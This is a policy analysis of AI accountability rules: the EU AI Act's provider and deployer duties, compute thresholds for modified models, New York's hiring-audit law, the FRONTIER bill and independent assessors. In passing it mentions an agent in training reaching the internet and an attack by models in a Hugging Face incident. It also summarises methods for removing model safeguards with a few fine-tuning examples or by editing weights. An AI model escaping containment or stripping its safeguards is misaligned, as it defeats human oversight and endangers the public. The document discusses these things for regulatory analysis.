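The provider of a high-risk system carries most of the duties under the Act, including conformity assessment and post-market monitoring, and the deployer has a shorter list. These roles depend on what a company does, so they can change. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other party takes on the provider's duties in three cases, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out:

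- **Rebranding.** It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification.** It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- **Repurposing.** It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result.

Suppose the vendor has 300 customers, and the retailer retrains its copy of the tool so heavily that the change counts as a substantial modification. The retailer now needs a technical file, a quality management system and a conformity assessment. The vendor is no longer the provider of that copy, but it remains the provider of the other 299.

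This is fair to the vendor, which cannot vouch for changes it did not make. But it moves the duties from a company with engineers and test data to one that may have neither. Most retailers will probably ask the vendor to make the change for them, which is the better outcome.

According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider what it has changed. The retailer's staff may not realise that their change was substantial, and the vendor may not know about it at all. Each company could then assume that the other is monitoring the tool. Requiring the retailer to send the vendor a short notice would prevent this and take very little effort.

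### What suppliers must tell the provider

When the retailer takes over as provider, the vendor has to help it, a duty the European Union spelled out in its 2026 amendments. Where relevant, the vendor must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give the retailer access for testing. The duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That exception is meant for ordinary products such as office assistants and makes little sense for a hiring tool, which is high-risk from the start.

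A separate rule covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, such as the developer whose model the provider builds on. The supplier and the provider must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of open general-purpose models are not.

The 2026 amendments added AI models to this rule by name and made breaches of either duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament's negotiators had settled on both changes in March, according to *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Without the fines, a large developer has little reason to answer questions from a small vendor.

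The rule works well for a chain of two companies, but in longer chains it is unclear who has to sign an agreement with whom. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that relies on eight suppliers of models, data and search, and 200 vendors build hiring tools on the agent. If every vendor needs an agreement with the agent company and with each of its suppliers, the vendors must sign 200 × 9 = 1,800 agreements. If each company deals only with its direct suppliers, 200 + 8 = 208 are enough, and when the agent company replaces a supplier, it needs one new agreement instead of the 200 that vendors would otherwise have to sign.

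Schnurr recommends the second arrangement, in which information passes along the chain from one company to the next. This is the only practical option where a vendor cannot identify the suppliers further up. The arrangement is weak because Article 25 contains almost no rules on what those suppliers owe each other. If the agent company's contract with a model developer does not require the developer to report new faults, the vendor will not hear of them, however good its own contract is.

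Schnurr would also limit a supplier's duty to requests that the provider needs to meet a specific legal obligation, and would let the provider ask for more when a part has more influence on the system's risks. Both limits are sensible, because a developer with thousands of customers could otherwise spend its time answering speculative questions.

A third proposal, from Schnurr, is more doubtful. It would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their marketing or other circumstances showed that they knew of such a use and accepted it. This is reasonable for a search engine that an agent happens to call. But if every major model developer did the same, vendors of hiring tools would have to build on models whose developers owed them nothing. The Act leaves open whether suppliers can exclude these uses. CERRE points out that the exception for providers who forbid high-risk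 changes has no counterpart in the rule for suppliers of parts.

Some information is too sensitive for a supplier to give to a provider, such as an unrepaired security weakness in a model. Schnurr suggests that the supplier could instead show it to an authority or a trusted third party, which would confirm to the provider that the supplier had dealt with the problem. Article 25 has no separate legal basis for this yet, because the supplier owes its duty to the provider.

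### What deployers must do

The retailer's own duties are in Article 26, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its marked-up text. They will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. The retailer must:

- use the tool as the instructions say, and give the job of overseeing it to people with the training and authority to overrule it;
- make sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data;
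- monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think the tool is dangerous, suspend it and inform the vendor and the authority;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the tool in decisions about them.

Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using most systems for listed purposes. Banks that use AI for credit scoring and insurers that use it to price life and health cover must do the same. The 2026 amendments let a deployer refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating its contents. A private retailer does not need to make a fundamental rights assessment, even though it may reject many people each year.

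Most of these duties depend on the vendor's instructions. If the instructions omit a problem, the retailer can follow them carefully and still miss it. The retailer also does not have to test for bias. The amendments allow deployers to use sensitive data for such tests under strict conditions but state that this "does not create any obligation" to run them. The retailer may therefore leave its data on real applicants and hiring decisions unexamined, even though no other party holds that data.

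Small employers could not be expected to run statistical tests, and a shop that hires six people a year would learn nothing from them. Large employers, however, could send the vendor yearly counts of applicants, shortlisted candidates and hires for each group, as far as they lawfully hold this information. The vendor could then combine the counts from many customers and find problems that no single customer would notice.

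### The one-third rule for modified models

A modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a change counts as significant, as a rule of thumb, if making it takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

Take a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the original training took

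6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations,

so the line is at 10^25. A modifier would have to train the model on about 3.3 trillion further tokens to reach it. A modifier that crosses the line has to meet the duties of a model provider, but only for its modification, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. For example, it adds its new data sources and training methods to the original documentation. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), and the modifier must notify the Commission and manage that risk.

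Developers often keep their training computation secret. A modifier that does not know the figure can use one third of the Act's general thresholds instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company that modifies the model above with 5 × 10^24 operations would exceed this threshold, but would be below the threshold based on the original figure if it knew that figure. The developer can therefore decide its customer's legal position by publishing or withholding the figure.

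Computation is a poor measure of danger when a modification is cheap. The table compares three changes to the same model.

| Modification | Further training | Operations | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company extends the model to new languages | 4 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 120% |
| The hiring vendor fine-tunes it on 100,000 applications | 100 million tokens | 3 × 10^20 | 0.003% |
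| Somebody trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, with 10,000 examples | 5 million tokens | 1.5 × 10^19 | 0.00015% |

The most dangerous change uses the least computation, about a twentieth of what the vendor uses. Real attacks can use even less. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reports removing the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) describes stopping open models from refusing by editing their weights without further training, a change that would count as zero computation under the one-third rule.

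Thousands of companies fine-tune models much as the hiring vendor does, and the rule avoids needlessly treating each of them as a model provider. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could decide that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computation that takes. It should say so in its guidelines, with an exception for researchers who remove safeguards to study them and do not pass the model on.

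A modifier can also reach the limit over several rounds of training. Ten rounds of 2 × 10^24 operations each add up to 2 × 10^25, twice the limit in the example, though each round alone is well below it. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether to add such rounds together, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. The Commission should add them together, since it already does so for the stages of a developer's own training.

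Below the threshold, responsibility is less clear. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original developer remains responsible for the modified model, unless the modifier markets it under its own name. The Act does not oblige modifiers to tell the developer what they have changed. Orrick therefore advises developers to require this disclosure in their licences, along with audit rights, limits on what the customer may change, and compensation if the customer's change leads to a fine.

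This can work for a model that customers reach through an API, because the developer can see the fine-tuning and refuse it. It works badly for downloadable models. A free licence with too many conditions no longer counts as open-source under the Act, although the Commission accepts reasonable safety restrictions. Anyone planning to remove the safeguards will ignore the licence anyway. The sites that host modified models are easier to reach than the people who upload them. CERRE (2025) observed that the Act barely considers such platforms, even though they could be pivotal for monitoring risks. Requiring them to take down models advertised as stripped of safeguards would make such models harder to find, though it would not stop determined criminals.

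Companies that modify a model only for internal use may be exempt from the provider's duties even above the threshold. The Act's preamble sets three conditions, which CERRE describes as open to interpretation. The internal process must not be essential to a product or service for others, it must not affect people's rights, and the model must not pose systemic risk. A retailer that used its own modified model to rank job applicants would fail the second condition.

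### Four hospital systems and one update

In the hospital described earlier, System A rates patients' risk before an operation and System C monitors them on the ward. A planned update to System A left 80 of every 1,000 patients with looser alarm settings in System C. Suppose one of those 80 then deteriorates at night and the alarm sounds too late.

| Party | What it can see | What the Act requires of it |
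|---|---|---|
| System A's vendor | Its own ratings before and after the update | Monitor System A and, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems |
| System C's vendor | Alarm data that the hospital shares | Keep System C compliant and monitor it |
| The hospital | All four systems and the patients | Follow each product's instructions, check the input data it controls, and report and suspend a dangerous system |

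System A's vendor can point out that its product is more accurate and that the update followed its plan. It can hardly fulfil its duty to monitor interactions with System C if it does not know that System C exists. Schnurr proposes that suppliers' duties arise only under a direct contract. Under that rule, System A's vendor would also owe System C's vendor no information, because the hospital connected the systems and the two vendors have no contract with each other.

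If System C's vendor states in its instructions that the system is valid only with a particular version of System A, the hospital broke those instructions by accepting the update. If the vendor says nothing about versions, it arguably failed to deal with a foreseeable risk, since it designed the alarm to rely on another product's ratings.

The hospital is the only party that could have noticed the change in time, but its legal duty to do so is weak. It must check input data only as far as it controls that data, and it cannot alter System A's ratings. One could argue that the hospital has created a fifth system by joining the four, and is its provider. CERRE leaves open how to assign responsibility in such a case. The Commission's draft guidelines extend to interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. But those guidelines cover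 only whether a system is high-risk, and all four systems here are already high-risk.

Under the present text, each vendor is responsible for its own product, but nobody is clearly responsible for the combination. The hospital should be responsible for it, because it chose the connections and can test them. It would need help, since few hospitals have the staff to examine how four products interact. If a company sells the software that links the products, that company should be responsible instead, because it can test a common combination once for hundreds of hospitals.

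### An office assistant that begins to rank applicants

When recruiters gradually start using a general-purpose office assistant to compare candidates, as in CERRE's other case, responsibility depends partly on how the assistant's maker describes it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the maker advertises the assistant to recruiters.

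If the maker has not excluded recruitment, it is the provider of a high-risk system and has to put the assistant through a conformity assessment, while the employer is a deployer. This makes sense because the maker can test or block the ranking of candidates for all its customers at once. But a strict reading of the draft would make most general assistants high-risk, and their makers would probably respond by excluding recruitment in all their materials.

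Once the maker has consistently excluded recruitment, the employer's position has two possible readings. On one reading, the employer has changed the assistant's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer must then carry out the conformity assessment and cannot demand any documents from the maker, because the exclusion also ends the maker's duty to cooperate.

The other reading starts from the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A recruiter who types a new kind of question has changed none of these. Her use falls outside the intended purpose but does not clearly replace it with another. If the purpose has not changed, the system is not high-risk, and the Act's high-risk rules would bind no one, not even the employer as deployer. An assistant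 that nobody has assessed would still help to choose who gets an interview. Data protection and discrimination law would apply to the employer, but applicants can rarely use these laws if they do not know that the assistant played a part.

The employer should be responsible once it knows, or could easily find out, that its recruiters regularly compare candidates this way. It can ask them or check the usage records, while the maker may have promised not to read its customers' conversations. Most employers would be unable to carry out a full conformity assessment, so in practice the rule would push them to stop the comparisons or buy an assessed tool. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and should use them to clarify how much informal use amounts to a new purpose, and who is responsible when an agent starts to screen applicants without being asked.

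### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 depends on employers to recognise that they are using an automated employment decision tool. The law, enforced since July 2023, forbids them to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit measures how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Many people treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In an earlier example, the hiring tool shortlisted 22% of suitable older applicants and 30% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.73. The New York audit would have missed this because it does not cover age.

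The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors can decide that the law does not apply, and does not have to explain that decision to anyone.

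For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have used such a tool, may have decided that theirs was exempt, or may have broken the law. Nobody outside the company can tell which, so the study could not establish how many employers failed to comply. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean the tools were fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason to conclude that the law did not cover them.

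The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% did not reach the right department. Better call handling would help, but applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know about, and an employer that considers itself exempt will not tell them it uses one.

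These figures measure only what employers published, so they do not show that employers are bad at using hiring tools responsibly. They do show that a duty is nearly impossible to enforce when the party responsible can decide it is exempt without telling anyone. EU law avoids part of this problem. A provider that considers its tool for a listed use exempt must record its reasons and register the tool, and an authority can ask to see the assessment. But an employer whose recruiters gradually start using a general assistant leaves no such record.

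New York could ask every large employer to declare whether it uses software to score or rank applicants and, if it claims an exemption, why. It could also ask vendors for lists of their customers in the city. The department could then check the declarations against those lists without waiting for complaints.

### Dividing responsibility inside one company

When work is split between departments, it can also happen that none of them takes responsibility. Under Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced models allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines these responsibilities. The September incident at OpenAI, in which an agent in training reached the internet, helps illustrate each one, although OpenAI may divide the work differently.

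- **Risk ownership** belongs to the managers whose work creates the risk. In September, the owner would be the manager in charge of the training run, who has to make sure that somebody stops it promptly.
- **Support and monitoring** covers the specialists who help the owners manage risk and check how well they do it. They would have noticed that the response took two and a half hours and pressed for a faster one.
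- **Risk assurance** means checking that the whole arrangement works. An internal auditor, or an outside one, could stage a false alarm and time the response.
- **Risk oversight** belongs to the board or one of its committees, which questions the executives and can demand changes.

The company has to describe this division in its safety framework. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. A monitoring team needs computing power because it cannot watch every training run if the researchers have priority on the machines.

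Separating ownership from assurance matters most, because a manager who is judged on finishing a model by October should not also certify that its training is safe. Dividing duties also helps an outside supervisor find out whose job it was to answer an alert that went unanswered for two hours. But all four groups work for the same company, and a board that wants an early release can overrule all of them.

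## Choosing and paying the independent assessor

A company's board can overrule anyone who works for the company, but not an outside assessor. This protection is weaker if the company picks the assessor, pays the fee and can pick a different one next year. Companies choose their own assessors in New York's audits of hiring tools, in EU checks on medical devices and under the EU's Code of Practice.

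### Four kinds of assessor

The table shows the usual position of each candidate, although a particular law can give any of them more or less.

| Assessor | Powers | Access | Expertise | Source of money | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company | Those in its contract | What the company or a law allows | Varies; often best on procedures | The company | The company decides what to do, unless a law requires publication |
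| Licensed verification organisation | Can report to the government | A legal right, if the licensing law grants one | The licence sets a minimum | Usually the company | The government learns of it and may act |
| Industry standards body | Can set rules for members and expel them | What members agree to | Strong, because members lend staff | Members' fees | Members often settle it in private |
| Public authority | From none (a testing institute) to fines and bans (the EU AI Office) | By law or by agreement | Good, but government pay limits hiring | Taxes or levies | An authority can order changes; an institute can only warn |

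Companies often hire outsiders for help, which is different from submitting to a check. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by large developers, some outside assessors add expertise or staff that a developer lacks, and their work is more about designing specialised tests than evaluating the developer's claims. Such help is valuable for dangers like biological weapons, where few developers have enough specialists. But an assessor who designs a developer's tests should not later certify that those tests were good enough.

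Assessors can also depend on a company that pays them no fee. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It was fair for OpenAI to bear the cost, but OpenAI could have limited the investigation by supplying fewer credits. METR also used a model from the same family as those that carried out the attack to run the analysis, and such a model might overlook behaviour it shares with them.

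In a comment on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research agrees that assessors' need to stay on good terms with developers is concerning, but says Redwood is mostly free of this problem because it would survive losing its official relationships with them. Outside income lets an assessor write a harsh report, but the developer can still deny it access in future. An assessor therefore needs both funding and access rights that the developer does not control.

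A licensed verification organisation can have both if the law provides them. A government can also revoke its licence for poor work, which would put it out of business.

Industry bodies have worked well in at least one dangerous field. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect its members' plants and keeps most of its findings confidential. The operators had a strong common interest, because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. A government regulator could also shut a plant down. AI developers have a weaker common interest, since they might gain customers from a competitor's accident. No American regulator yet has comparable powers over them.

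Public authorities don't need the company's business, and some have real power. Their main difficulty is hiring people who could earn far more at a developer. The EU partly addresses this through Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Combining the experts' skill with the authority's legal powers is better than relying on either alone, though 60 part-time experts cannot replace a permanent staff.

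### The FRONTIER bill's size thresholds

The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would use two kinds of private assessor, and a developer's size would determine which it needs. The details here come from the July 2026 text, which one of the bill's original backers has since revised.

| Developer | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
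| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A yearly audit and a licensed verifier |

A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, and its affiliates' revenue and spending count toward them. A developer that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would need the audit but not the verifier, even if its models were as dangerous as those of a competitor that earned $6 billion.

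The yearly audit checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. The first audit is due within a year of the bill becoming law or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and no payment may depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems the audit needs, but can require her to read documents on its premises and restrict her notes. Her signed report describes her methods, the developer's internal controls, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the framework. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

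A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence. To get the licence, the IVO must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan that covers its tests, staff qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every element of the plan adequate. The IVO then continually assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally.

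### Compliance and adequacy

The auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, and the verifier checks whether those promises were good enough, so a company can pass either assessment and fail the other.

OpenAI's September incident shows how an auditor's work differs from a verifier's. Staff took two and a half hours to stop the run, despite the company's 30-minute rule for critical alerts. If the rule was part of OpenAI's framework and covered this alert, an auditor could compare it with the log and report a breach. A verifier would ask whether 30 minutes is short enough, given how much an agent can do online in that time. That question would apply even if staff had met the deadline.

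Checking compliance and judging adequacy need different skills. An auditor who knows how to trace records and interview staff can do much of the compliance work, with some technical help. To judge adequacy, the assessor has to understand what the model can do and how the safeguards might fail.

A compliance audit on its own also encourages companies to promise less, since each precise promise in a framework is one an auditor may find broken. A cautious lawyer will advise the company to write "We will investigate alerts promptly" rather than "within 30 minutes". An auditor has to take the framework as it is, but a verifier can object to the vaguer wording.

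The bill's standard for adequacy is hard to apply. Safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $100 billion and believes it has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. The expected harm is

0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion,

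so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is $200 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The standard also tolerates more danger from a more profitable model, even if the people at risk gain little from it.

The bill has the Under Secretary write minimum requirements for assessments, which could make the standard more practical. For example, the requirements could specify how many hours of expert attack a safeguard must withstand. Verifiers might still disagree about whether that number was right, but they would all be measuring the same thing.

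### Reports to the government and loss of licence

The verifier must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This is one of the bill's best provisions, because the developer cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings along with this opinion.

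If the verifier later learns something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to report this as well. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a verifier's results.

If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It cannot stop a release itself. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days with a provisional order, and for renewable periods of 90 days with a final one. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day. This division of powers is sensible because a private organisation should not be able to close down part of a competitor's or client's business, and an official who takes that decision can answer for it in court.

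The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was materially misleading, its methods have become obsolete, or it is no longer independent of the industry. The verifier also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

That last rule punishes careless approval, but a verifier could protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of. A report with 200 recommendations would be nearly useless to an official who has to decide which few matter. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring verifiers to rank their findings.

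The bill bars the developer from making the auditor's payment depend on the result. It has no such express rule for the verifier, whose conflicts of interest it leaves to later regulations. The developer chooses both the auditor and the verifier. Because each verifier proposes its own methods, a developer could compare the licensed organisations and hire the one with the easiest tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report each year on the market for verifiers and on anything that threatens their independence. Those reports might reveal that developers were choosing verifiers for their easy tests, but would not prevent it.

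### The bill's progress in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to consider the bill in September and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

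Trahan now has a revised version of the bill, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared it with two rival bills on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The revised FRONTIER bill relies on licensed verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
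- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill also uses verifiers, but requires government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI bill, a discussion draft with backers from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use.

Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI draft the strongest, but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

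The July text of the FRONTIER bill would also have stopped states from requiring their own outside audits of catastrophic risk, which would have prevented the Illinois audits from starting. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### State laws and the White House accord

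Illinois, where audits begin in 2028, requires outside assessment only of compliance. California has worked on who may act as an assessor. Its legislature has passed SB 813, which would require the state to certify independent verification organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, as The Next Web reported in September. The governor can still veto the bill. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Virginia has chosen to study independent verification before deciding whether to license verifiers.

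A register is a modest step because it identifies auditors without assessing their competence. But complaints about one auditor from several clients' employees would be useful to a licensing body later. Certification does more to exclude incompetent assessors. Neither measure stops a company from choosing the most lenient assessor on the list.

The federal government has meanwhile obtained promises. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on several with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,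 lists them:

| What each company has promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| An outside auditor, hired but not necessarily at work | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

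As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards it would presumably check. That could help if the auditor gets to comment on the drafts, but it would then be checking rules it had helped to write.

The accord is still worth having because six of the largest companies in the industry will have to find an auditor and agree on terms of access a year before Illinois requires any audit. If they published their contracts with the auditors, including the fees and scope, lawmakers could learn a good deal about what a real audit involves. Otherwise, outsiders will learn only that each company has hired an auditor.

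### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

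- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they made part of the auditors' pay depend on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors simply wrote down numbers that would pass.

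Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly about the plants assigned to them at random. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest auditors, caused the false reports.

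The experiment tested the four changes together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A government that adopted central payment without the repeat measurements might see a much smaller effect.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The Gujarat result applies best to assessments with a measurable answer. When an auditor measures soot in a chimney, somebody else can check the number the following week. An assessment of the hiring tool is almost as easy to check, because a second assessor can run the same applicants through the same version and compare the shortlisting rates. A compliance audit of a frontier developer is also fairly easy to check, since another auditor can see whether a log contains a test. There is no comparable measurement for whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Two verifiers can honestly disagree about that, and a re-check cannot easily identify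 which one was careless.

Re-checks also work better when there are many findings to check. If an assessor makes *n* false findings and the authority repeats a random share *r* of all findings, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If the authority repeats 20% of findings, an auditor with ten false readings has an 89% chance of being caught, but a verifier that produces one report a year on a single developer, with one false conclusion in it, has a 20% chance. The authority would therefore have to repeat the central tests in every report on a frontier developer, which is affordable because there are so few of these developers.

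Random assignment requires several eligible assessors, as there were in Gujarat. Suppose there are six frontier developers and three qualified verifiers. If one verifier has recently worked for four of the developers, and another has nobody who can assess biological weapons, some developers will have only one possible verifier, so their assignment can't be random. AI assurance is still fragmented and largely ad hoc, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), which discusses the case for turning it into a profession. The think tank interface wants the AI Office and EU member states to build up the market through competitions and grants, and to explore expanding governments' own ability to test models. Both would help, but expanding government testing is more urgent for frontier models, because a private market with six customers may never support many competing firms.

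Central payment carries over most easily, because it works even with a single assessor. An assessor paid this way no longer risks losing next year's fee over an unwelcome report, but may still hope for consulting work, free credits or a job at the developer. Assessors therefore also need limits on other business with the companies they examine and a waiting period before they can join one.

A levy on vendors could pay for the audits. Suppose 200 vendors of hiring tools have a combined yearly revenue of €2 billion, and an audit costs €40,000. Auditing every vendor would cost €8 million, or 0.4% of their revenue. An authority could collect that share from each vendor and assign the auditors by lot. A vendor with €1 million in revenue would pay €4,000, while one with €100 million would pay €400,000. The large vendors would object that they were subsidising their smaller competitors, and an authority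 might cap the levy as a compromise.

The FRONTIER bill already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large frontier developers to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could extend those fees to pay for the auditors and verifiers, and let the Under Secretary draw the assessor at random from the qualified licence-holders. Random selection matters because a government that picked freely could send a hostile verifier to a company the president disliked. Developers should be able to reject an assessor for a specific reason, such as current work for a competitor, but not because they expect a bad report.

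### Missing standards and the cost to small firms

Some critics argue that outside assessment is premature because nobody has agreed on what to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists the benefits of outside assessors, such as fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. But it warns that it remains notoriously hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and says there is little agreement about which risks are most important. If a law locked in today's tests, companies could still be passing them years after they became obsolete.

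In their Carnegie report on California's frontier law, Singer, Ziosi and others accept that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but point out that delay can leave society exposed to serious risks. They therefore favour gathering evidence before writing stricter rules. They also say California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

Others think disclosure without compulsory outside checks is too weak even as a start. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites an earlier expert report for California that used the tobacco industry to warn that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. ARI expects California to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases unless someone independent verifies companies' claims.

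The lack of standards is a much stronger argument against adequacy assessments than against compliance audits, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without an agreed theory of AI risk. Illinois was therefore right to begin with compliance, but it should add adequacy assessments once verifiers have tried their methods on a few companies.

Small companies object that compulsory audits can drive them out and leave the market to large firms, because an audit costs much the same whether the client has ten employees or ten thousand. This objection is weak for frontier models, because a company with $1 billion to spend on AI can afford an auditor. It is much stronger for hiring tools, where a vendor with €1 million in revenue would spend 4% of it, and perhaps all its profit, on a €40,000 audit.

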